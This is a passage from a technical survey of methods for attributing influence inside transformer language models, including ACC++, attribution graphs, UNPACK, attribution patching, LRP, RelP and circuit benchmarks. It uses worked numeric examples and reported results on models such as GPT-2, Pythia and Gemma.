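In the example with X and Y, the attention weight rises from 0.33 to 0.79 during the first step. X gets a total of zero because it raises all three scores equally, and Y gets the whole increase of 0.45. For a head with 20 positions and $k = 2.5$, the search would stop at a weight of 0.125, 2.5 times an equal share.

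To trace a circuit, Franco and colleagues first apply these steps to the attention weights of the components that directly affect the output, then repeat the process for the heads that wrote the selected signals. On the IOI task, the resulting graphs averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 Small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for the earlier ACC method. Their components matched known circuits about as well.

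Even a small graph may include signals that aren't needed, because ACC++ doesn't update its ranking as it removes candidates and so may remove more than necessary. Lowering an attention weight also may not change the model's answer. Experiments therefore tested the effect of removing some of the selected signals from the model. This often changed performance on the task measurably, while removing random signals had much weaker effects.

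They also had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if, in a second check, the description matched those texts significantly more often than random ones. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A vague description can pass this test, which is meant only to separate real patterns from noise.

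The circuits also show that one head can do the same job through different mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for IOI prompts fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the other name. The same late head copies the correct name in both groups. Four earlier heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair if it comes second, but the late head relies on more general cues about sentence structure if it comes first. A relevance score averaged over both kinds of prompt would mix the two mechanisms. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups based on the wording of the prompt instead.

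ACC++ has two main limitations. The researchers chose the stopping threshold by looking at typical attention weights, and a lower threshold for $k$ gives larger graphs. The method also does not trace what caused a feedforward block to write a signal, so a chain ends when it reaches one.

### Adding up chains in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs trace chains of influence through feedforward blocks but treat attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues replace the feedforward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the outputs of all later feedforward blocks. With only this change, the model predicts the same next token as the original 18-layer model on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in for each prompt they study, so that the activations match the original model's exactly.

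The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the virtual weight between the source and the target. With attention patterns and $Z$ frozen, the weights of all edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

To include influence through other features, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. The results form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The entries of $A^2$ add up all paths with two steps, those of $A^3$ all paths with three steps, and so on. The total influence is

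$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after a limited number of terms because edges only lead forward through the model.

Suppose an embedding E contributes 4 to a feature F and 1 directly to a logit L, and F contributes 3 to L. E supplies all of F's input, 25% of L's and, through F, the other 75%. With the nodes in the order E, F, L, the matrices are

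$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = 0$$

E's total influence on L is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and F's is 0.75. E ranks above F because F is active only as a result of E. F would rank higher if only direct edges counted.

Taking absolute values removes the signs. If F contributed −1 to L instead of 3, E's direct and indirect effects would cancel, and removing E would leave the logit unchanged. But E's influence would still be 1, the highest possible value.

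Ameisen and colleagues use total influence to prune graphs that can have millions of edges. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

### How well influence predicts ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested total influence by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They measured how much the activations of later features changed relative to their original values and compared the size of the change with the influence in the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72.

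Total influence best predicted how much ablating a feature changed the model's output probabilities, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the logit. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation alone. Indirect paths therefore contain useful information that direct attribution misses.

The test is easier to pass because the researchers kept attention patterns frozen during the ablations too. A feature's direct effect on another feature then depends on the same fixed weights used to draw the graph, so the measured effect almost has to match the graph. Only the indirect effects really test the graph. The experiment also cannot detect influence through attention patterns.

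The predictions become less reliable over many layers. In another test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and the replacement, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

Part of the influence also comes from errors, which a graph cannot trace further back. On one example prompt, the embeddings accounted for 61% of the influence on the output and errors for the rest. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Once suppressed, these features are inactive, so the graph does not show the suppression. The researchers found it by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

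The length of a chain depends on the choice of units. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path, all through features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder combines these features into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the original model, features for Copenhagen and Denmark may strengthen each other over several layers, and the simpler graph would hide this.

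### Scoring heads and feedforward blocks

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, traces influence through both attention patterns and chains of components across layers. It uses the original model's heads and feedforward blocks, so it doesn't require training a transcoder, and it runs the model only once per prompt.

UNPACK starts with a score for how strongly one component affects a later head or feedforward block. Let $k_s(j)$ be component $s$'s contribution to a head's attention score for position $j$, with the query fixed, and let $k_s(m)$ be its contribution to the pre-activation of neuron $m$. The scores are

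$$R^{\text{attention}}_s = \text{std}_j\big(k_s(j)\big), \qquad R^{\text{feedforward}}_s = \sqrt{\sum_m k_s(m)^2}$$

In the earlier example, X scores 0 because it adds the same amount at every position, and Y scores 0.94. For a feedforward block, adding the same amount to every pre-activation does change the neurons' outputs, so the score is the Euclidean length of the whole list of contributions. Contributions of 3 and −4 to two neurons give a score of 5.

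Chen and colleagues tested these scores on five Pythia models. They selected five components from each layer, with scores ranging from low to high, and calculated the total effect of each on later blocks. They then subtracted each component's output from the input of either all later attention blocks or all later feedforward blocks, and measured the change in perplexity. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and the change in perplexity, calculated within each layer and then averaged.

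| Model | Attention blocks | Feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high across a fortyfold range of model sizes. However, the researchers chose components with widely different scores, which are easier to rank correctly. They also did not compare their scores with a simpler one, such as the length of each component's output vector, so it is unclear how much the attention and feedforward weights improve the ranking.

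### Tracing credit backward

To explain a whole prediction, UNPACK starts from the output and passes credit back through the model:

1. Give each component at the final position its direct logit attribution as credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read from, based on its attention weights and the value vectors there.
3. Give a third of each position's credit to the key, a third to the query and a third to the value.
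4. Divide each third among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the key, query or value side.
5. Divide a feedforward block's credit among its neurons, then among the earlier components that contributed to their pre-activations.
6. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Unlike information flow routes, UNPACK allows negative credit and follows queries and keys as well as values.

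The equal division in the third step is a convention, not a result derived from the model. If a head always attends to the previous token, its attention pattern doesn't depend on the words, yet two thirds of its credit would still go through the query and key.

### Why shares can explode

When UNPACK divides credit among components, it needs their shares of a total. If $r_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, the obvious share is

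$$\text{share}_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Splitting credit in proportion to contributions fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9 total 1, so their shares of the total are also 10 and −9, and a credit of 2 is split into 20 and −18. These still sum to 2, but after three such steps, a single path could carry a thousand times the original credit.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum size for the denominator:

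$$D = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big) \cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|, \; \beta \sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

They use $\beta = 0.8$. In the example, the absolute values add up to 19, so $D$ is 15.2 and the shares are 0.66 and −0.59. No share can be larger than $1/\beta = 1.25$.

The shares now add up to only 0.07, so 93% of the credit is lost at this step. Less extreme cases also lose credit, because with $\beta = 0.8$ the minimum applies whenever opposing contributions make up more than a tenth of the total size. Oskin found that the contributions against a predicted token typically added up to seven times the net contribution, a ratio at which the shares would add up to about 8%. His figure is for single neurons and attention dimensions, so the loss should be smaller for whole heads and feedforward blocks, where some of the cancellation happens inside a component.

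Chen and colleagues tried different values of $\beta$ on ten IOI prompts. The last column gives the average credit of the correct name as a percentage of all positive credit.

| $\beta$ | Correct name ranked above first mention of the other name | Correct name ranked above second mention | Average credit of the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | −0.6% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 22.1% |
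| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 32.1% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |

The rankings are stable once $\beta$ is at least 0.2, but the amounts keep rising as $\beta$ increases. Comparing the credit of two tokens is therefore safer than interpreting either percentage alone. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by taking absolute values before dividing, but this loses the signs.

### Results on the name task

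In an IOI prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Alice". Chen and colleagues checked how often UNPACK gave the correct name the most credit across 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small. They compared six variants. Three trace only the key input to each head, and three trace all three inputs. In each group, the basic variant follows single neurons, the length variant scores feedforward inputs by vector length, and the aligned variant gives more credit to vectors that point in the same direction as the block's actual output.

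| Inputs traced | Variant | Correct name above first mention of the other name | Correct name highest | Highest, ignoring the start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Basic | 55% | 2% | 38% |
| Key | Length | 70% | 1% | 55% |
| Key | Aligned | 78% | 21% | 58% |
| Key, query and value | Basic | 99% | 64% | 99% |
| Key, query and value | Length | 99% | 51% | 98% |
| Key, query and value | Aligned | 99% | 97% | 98% |

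Tracing all three inputs made the largest difference. The aligned variant mainly helps with the marker at the start of each text, which receives a lot of attention even when it provides little information. In the heads that copy names, the marker's value vector was almost perpendicular to the output (cosine similarity 0.08, compared with 0.93 for the correct name).

A method could also rank the correct name first just because the model copies it. The researchers therefore made the wrong name, "Bob", the target. Previous work found that the model detects the repetition at the second "Bob" and then suppresses that name. In the aligned variant with all three inputs, the first "Bob" got 22% of the positive credit and the second got 7%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second "Bob"'s position got 24% when it was the target and 9% when it was not. The second "Bob"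 therefore got about as little credit as an unrelated name, which fits the known mechanism.

The same variant gave the correct name the most credit on 76% of prompts in Pythia-160M and on every prompt in the four larger Pythia models. The first mention of the wrong name also got more credit than the second in all five models. The gap was 81 percentage points in the 1.4-billion-parameter model but 32 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so it did not grow steadily with size.

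### Finding connections between heads

UNPACK can start from a head instead of a logit. Wang and colleagues had found connections in GPT-2 Small by replacing activations, and Chen and colleagues used UNPACK in this way to look for the same connections. In that circuit, induction heads and duplicate-token heads help detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass on the signal to avoid it, and name-mover heads copy the other name. The table shows how highly UNPACK ranked the expected heads and how often they appeared among its strongest results.

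| Receiving heads | Input | Expected source | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Query | Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| Inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| Inhibition | Value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Key | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK recovered all of these connections, and whether each one runs through the query, key or value, without replacing any activations. A head-by-head score for the value alone would have missed how inhibition heads change the name-mover heads' queries.

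However, the ranking included only attention heads after the first layer. Chen and colleagues explain that feedforward blocks and early heads have high totals because so many paths pass through them, not necessarily because they are important to the task. Each total is the sum of the absolute credits of the paths through a component. If 500 paths through an early block have a credit of 0.01 each and another 500 have −0.01 each, the block's total is 10 even though its net credit is zero. It would rank above a later head with a single path and a credit of 2.

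The number of paths also grows so quickly with depth that the researchers drop those with very little credit and store at most 2,000 for each starting head. They can therefore miss a route made up of many weak paths, especially in deeper models. This does not affect the credit for each token, which they calculate without listing the paths.

All tests of UNPACK's backward tracing use the IOI task, where earlier experiments had already identified the circuit. The researchers therefore knew which kinds of head to look for and which input to trace through. On a new task, nobody would know whether a high-ranking feedforward block was important or had only accumulated credit from many paths.

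## Gradients, patching and relevance propagation

UNPACK divides credit step by step, moving backward through the model. Researchers can also trace influence backward with gradients, which training software already computes. The gradient of an output with respect to a component's activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. It accounts for every route from the component to the output, including those through other neurons and attention patterns. One backward pass computes it for all components. But the gradient reliably predicts only the effect of small changes, and removing a component is often a large change.

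### When a gradient equals a contribution

If the target is a neuron's pre-activation, and $Z$ and the other components' activations stay fixed, the gradient with respect to $c_s$ is the alignment divided by $Z$. Multiplying it by the activation gives exactly the contribution:

$$c_s \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial c_s} = \frac{c_s \langle \tilde{w}, u_s \rangle}{Z}$$

The two differ if $Z$ can change. Suppose again that a stream has two perpendicular terms of sizes 3 and 4, so that $Z = 5$, and that the terms contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron. Increasing either term also increases $Z$, which shrinks both contributions. Including this effect, gradient times activation is 0.92 for the first term and −0.92 for the second. These scores always add up to zero over a whole stream (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$), because scaling the whole stream up or down leaves the pre-activation unchanged.

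A different problem is that a nonlinearity can make the gradient overstate the effect of removing a component. In the example with the target neuron T, the logit is 3 times T's activation. On input 4, A contributes 4, so the gradient-based estimate is that removing A will lower the logit by 12, but the logit actually falls by 6.

On input 1, T's pre-activation is −2, where the ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero. Raising A's contribution from 0 to 4 raises the pre-activation to 2 and the logit to 6, but the gradient predicts no gain.

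### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures such changes by making them. A researcher runs the model on an original prompt $x$ and a contrasting prompt $x'$, then runs it on $x$ again with one component's activation replaced by its value from $x'$. The effect of component $n$ on an output measure $L$, such as the difference between two logits, is

$$L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

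The result includes indirect effects and any self-repair by later components, but every component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 feedforward neurons, and a researcher may want to patch each one separately at every token position.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster approximation, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient on the original prompt:

$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

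This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. For the pre-activation of a single neuron with $Z$ fixed, the direct part of the score is the change in the component's contribution between the two prompts, so it is signed and uses the contrasting prompt as its baseline.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) recounts Nanda's explanation of where the approximation fails. The approximation is poor when the whole residual stream at one position is replaced, because this is a large change and normalisation responds to it nonlinearly. It is also poor for the first feedforward block of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the embedding.

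AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, fixes two other failures. The first occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. The gradient through the softmax is then close to zero, even if a different query would move the attention elsewhere. AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key. The second occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass several times, blocks the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results.

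### Integrated gradients and edges

Integrated gradients, which ACC++ uses to explain attention weights, averages the gradient along the path from one value to another. As A's contribution to T rises from 0 to 4 on input 1, the gradient of the logit is 0 for the first half of the path and 3 for the second. Multiplying the average, 1.5, by the change of 4 gives 6, the true gain. The same calculation in reverse gives the true loss on input 4.

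A program has to approximate the average with a limited number of steps. If it measures the gradient at contributions of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, three of the five gradients are 3, and the estimate is 7.2.

The result also depends on whether other components change at the same time. The table below shows how the logit on input 4 changes when components take their values from input 1. B has the same value on both inputs, so its score is always zero.

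| Method | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one component at a time | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Attribution patching | −12 | −6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, all components moving together | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, each component moving alone | −6 | −6 | 6 |

Attribution patching is exact for C and D because neither change takes T's pre-activation below zero. When all components move together, T switches off halfway, so C and D get half the scores they would get alone. These scores still add up to −6, the change in the logit from replacing everything at once. Moving each component alone gives the same scores as activation patching, but it needs a separate path for each component.

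Researchers looking for circuits often score edges, the connections between pairs of components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the source's output by the gradient of $L$ with respect to the target's input. For a target neuron with fixed $Z$, this equals the change in the source's contribution times the effect of the target's pre-activation on $L$. For the edge from A to T, the score is −4 × 3 = −12. An EAP score therefore combines the source's influence on the target with the target's influence on the output, while Knittel and Pfister's score includes only the first.

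*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes two versions that use integrated gradients. EAP-IG-inputs moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other, and EAP-IG-activations moves internal activations instead. A variant that needs less compute averages the gradients on the two prompts and skips the steps between them. This gives the right answer for A only because T switches off exactly halfway. If T's bias were −4 instead of −5, removing A on input 4 would lower the logit by 9, but the two-point average would still give 6.

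### Relevance that passes backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the word "relevance" in a different sense from Knittel and Pfister. It treats relevance as a fixed quantity, usually equal to a chosen logit, that passes backward from the output and divides among the components of each layer. If $k_{ij}$ is the contribution of component $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, the basic rule is

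$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{k_{ij}}{\sum_m k_{mj} + b_j} \, R_j$$

Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. A nonlinear activation function passes its relevance back unchanged.

On input 4, this gives the same credits as holding T's nonlinearity fixed, including 12 for A and −15 for T's bias. The four components together get 21, and the bias brings the total down to the logit, 6. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, explain that the original version of LRP counts each bias as an extra neuron with an activation of one, which makes the total equal the logit. Without these extra neurons, the input tokens' relevance adds up to the logit only in a model with no biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check that a program implements LRP correctly.

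LRP can also start from an internal neuron. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot et al., 2019) adapted it to measure how relevant any neuron in a transformer is to any later one. Unlike the variance-based score, this score follows indirect routes and keeps its sign, but it describes one input at a time. A neuron's share at each step is its contribution divided by the sum of all contributions, so shares can become very large when large contributions nearly cancel, as in UNPACK without its minimum denominator.

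Voita and colleagues used this method to rank the attention heads in translation models. For each word a model produced, they started from the highest logit, added up the relevance of all the neurons in a head, and divided by the total for the layer. They averaged the results over a set of sentences. A few heads in each layer ranked far above the others. Most of these top heads attended to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one, such as the subject of a verb. In the first layer, the top head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained at least one uncommon word.

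As a check, they trained the English-to-Russian models further with a penalty for every head in use. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads. When only 4 were left, the subtitle model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, had fallen by 0.25 points from about 32. Heads with the roles that LRP had ranked highly were the last to be removed. However, some roles moved to other heads during this training, so the experiment is better evidence for the importance of the roles than for the exact ranking of the heads.

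### Rules for transformers

The basic rule covers only sums. Attention, normalisation and gated neurons also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, so researchers have developed additional rules. Most of these rules hold part of the calculation fixed at its value from the actual run.

| Part of the model | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | $Z$ |
| GELU and similar functions | The ratio of the function's output to its input |
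| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product in a gated neuron | Half of the product |

With these rules, LRP is gradient times activation in a simplified model. A program can run the original model as usual and treat the chosen quantities as constants when it computes gradients. Arras and colleagues prove that this method gives the same scores as applying the rules explicitly. In their tests, it was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing program for one variant of LRP.

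The first rule holds $Z$ constant, as contributions do, and prevents the scores from cancelling to zero. The rule for gated neurons prevents double counting. If a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, ordinary gradient times activation gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Holding half of the product constant gives 3 to each factor, for a total of 6.

The GELU rule replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. At a pre-activation of −0.75, GELU is at the bottom of a shallow dip, so its gradient is almost zero, but the line's slope, which is output divided by input, is 0.23. The rule gives the exact change in output if the pre-activation moves to zero, while the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes. For ReLU the two slopes are the same, so the rule does not correct the prediction of 12 for A.

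Holding the attention weights constant leaves out the reasons a head attended where it did. AttnLRP instead gives half of a head's relevance to its value vectors and half to its attention weights. It then passes the second half through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If $S_j$ is the score for position $j$, $\alpha_j$ its attention weight and $R_j$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

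$$S_j \Big( R_j - \alpha_j \sum_k R_k \Big)$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two positions, which would contribute 6 and 2 if each received all the attention. The head's output is 4, of which the value vectors get 2 in total and the two attention weights get 1.5 and 0.5. The attention scores then receive 1 and −1 if both scores are 2, but 5 and −5 if both are 10, even though the attention weights and the output are the same in both cases. The scores' amounts also add up to 0, instead of the 2 assigned to the attention weights. According to Arras and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a softmax gives a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to something like a bias.

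Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to find neurons that mattered for a particular answer. In one example, they changed a model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off one neuron and activating others.

### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, uses LRP to improve attribution patching. It multiplies the same change in activation by the coefficient that LRP computes for the component, $\rho_n$, instead of by the gradient:

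$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \rho_n$$

RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swapped places. The table shows the Pearson correlations of attribution patching (AtP) and RelP with activation patching.

| Model | Stream, AtP | Stream, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Feedforward, AtP | Feedforward, RelP |
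|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
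| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in all but one of the 24 comparisons, and the improvement was largest for feedforward blocks and the residual stream. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the two methods differed only in their rules for normalisation and GELU, so these two changes account for the whole improvement. The researchers did not test them separately.

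Agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's best correlation with the patching results there was 0.62, which means it accounts for less than 40% of their variation. It is unclear whether the weaker agreement comes from the model's size or from something else particular to the model. The experiment covered only one task and did not include AtP* or integrated gradients.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did include integrated gradients. They looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that match a verb to its subject. With sparse autoencoder features as units, RelP's circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP did better when the units were individual neurons.

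About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues also used RelP but found neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. The number of units in a circuit therefore depends on more than the scoring method.

Researchers have also applied the same rules to the J-lens, a 2026 method for reading a model's internal states as words. It replaces the later layers, which the logit lens skips, with a single matrix of gradients averaged over many texts and positions, and then applies the unembedding matrix. It can therefore include indirect effects, but effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others cancel in the average.

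The R-lens computes this matrix with the LRP rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated neurons, and uses ordinary gradients for attention. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens does not show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no apparent advantage in the smallest models tested, but gave clearer results in the early layers of larger ones. Removing the directions it identified usually reduced accuracy more than removing those from the J-lens, although this test used only 30 questions.

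### Benchmarks for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods by the circuits they find. A method scores every edge in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of several sizes from the highest-scoring edges. It combines the results across sizes into a circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher if the circuits do the task well, and a circuit-model difference (CMD), which is lower if they behave like the full model.

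In the benchmark's original comparison, EAP-IG-inputs was the best method overall. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to improve on it by combining methods. One of these was edge pruning, a slower method that learns through training which edges to keep, which they started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores and ran for 1,000 steps. The table gives averages on the private test set, which covered IOI in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

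| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of EAP and both EAP-IG versions | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG-inputs | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging all four methods gave the highest CPR but only tied with EAP-IG-inputs on CMD. A CPR above 1 means that a circuit does better at the task than the whole model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. CMD is more relevant for a researcher who wants to know how the model works, and the extra computation did not improve it on average.

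Mondorf and colleagues also tried Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which did clearly worse than EAP-IG-inputs. This result fits the earlier finding that the routes contain general-purpose heads.

### Tests on input tokens

Scores for input tokens are easier to check than scores for internal components, because people can often tell which words should matter. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

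| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

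Gradient times input was no better than random scores in GPT-2 Small. LRP, which is essentially the same calculation with certain quantities held constant, found the subject 74% of the time. Holding those quantities constant ignores some of the ways the model could respond to a change, but it made the scores much more useful.

ALTI-Logit performed best in GPT-2 and AttnLRP in Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found an error in the earlier test of ALTI-Logit, which had counted the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score in GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on the earlier test's measure, in which a perfect ranking scores 1.

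The comparison gives a different result when the standard is the effect of removing a token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) masked each token of a text in turn and recorded the change in a BERT classifier's output. On short film reviews, these changes had an average correlation of 0.52 with LRP using fixed attention weights, but only 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both.

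AttnLRP therefore beat the simpler version of LRP at finding subjects in BERT but lost to it at predicting the effect of removing a word. You and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to the softmax rule, because switching to fixed attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. They also removed many tokens in order of score, and compared the damage from starting with the highest-scoring tokens to the damage from starting with the lowest-scoring. By this standard, AttnLRP was slightly better on short reviews and the simpler version on long ones.

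You et al. also show that AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In either order, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the output by 24. These losses add up to 72, so no method that divides 24 among the inputs can match all of them.

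The same thing happened in small trained networks that classify handwritten digits. Two networks had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied their query, key and value matrices. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and close to zero with the effect of removing single pixels. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removal. The networks had no softmax, which prevents such a reordering in an ordinary transformer.

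### How stable the scores are

Most of these tests average over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 Small on individual IOI prompts. An edge's effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt, even though the prompts all came from the same distribution. The approximations added further variation. A more accurate approximation cannot remove the variation already present in the exact effects.

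The same thing happens in the invented example. Replacing A's activation with its mean contribution of 1 lowers the logit by 6 on input 4, because T's pre-activation falls to −1. It changes nothing on the other three inputs. The average effect is −1.5, which doesn't match the effect on any of the four inputs.

Small changes in average scores can also move edges across the threshold for inclusion in a circuit. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each dataset, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common would score 0.33. They also varied the prompt wording, the kind of replacement activation and how they combined scores across prompts.

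In GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. On a task where the model completes a range of years, varying several choices at once gave many different circuits in GPT-2 Small, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the resulting circuits differ.
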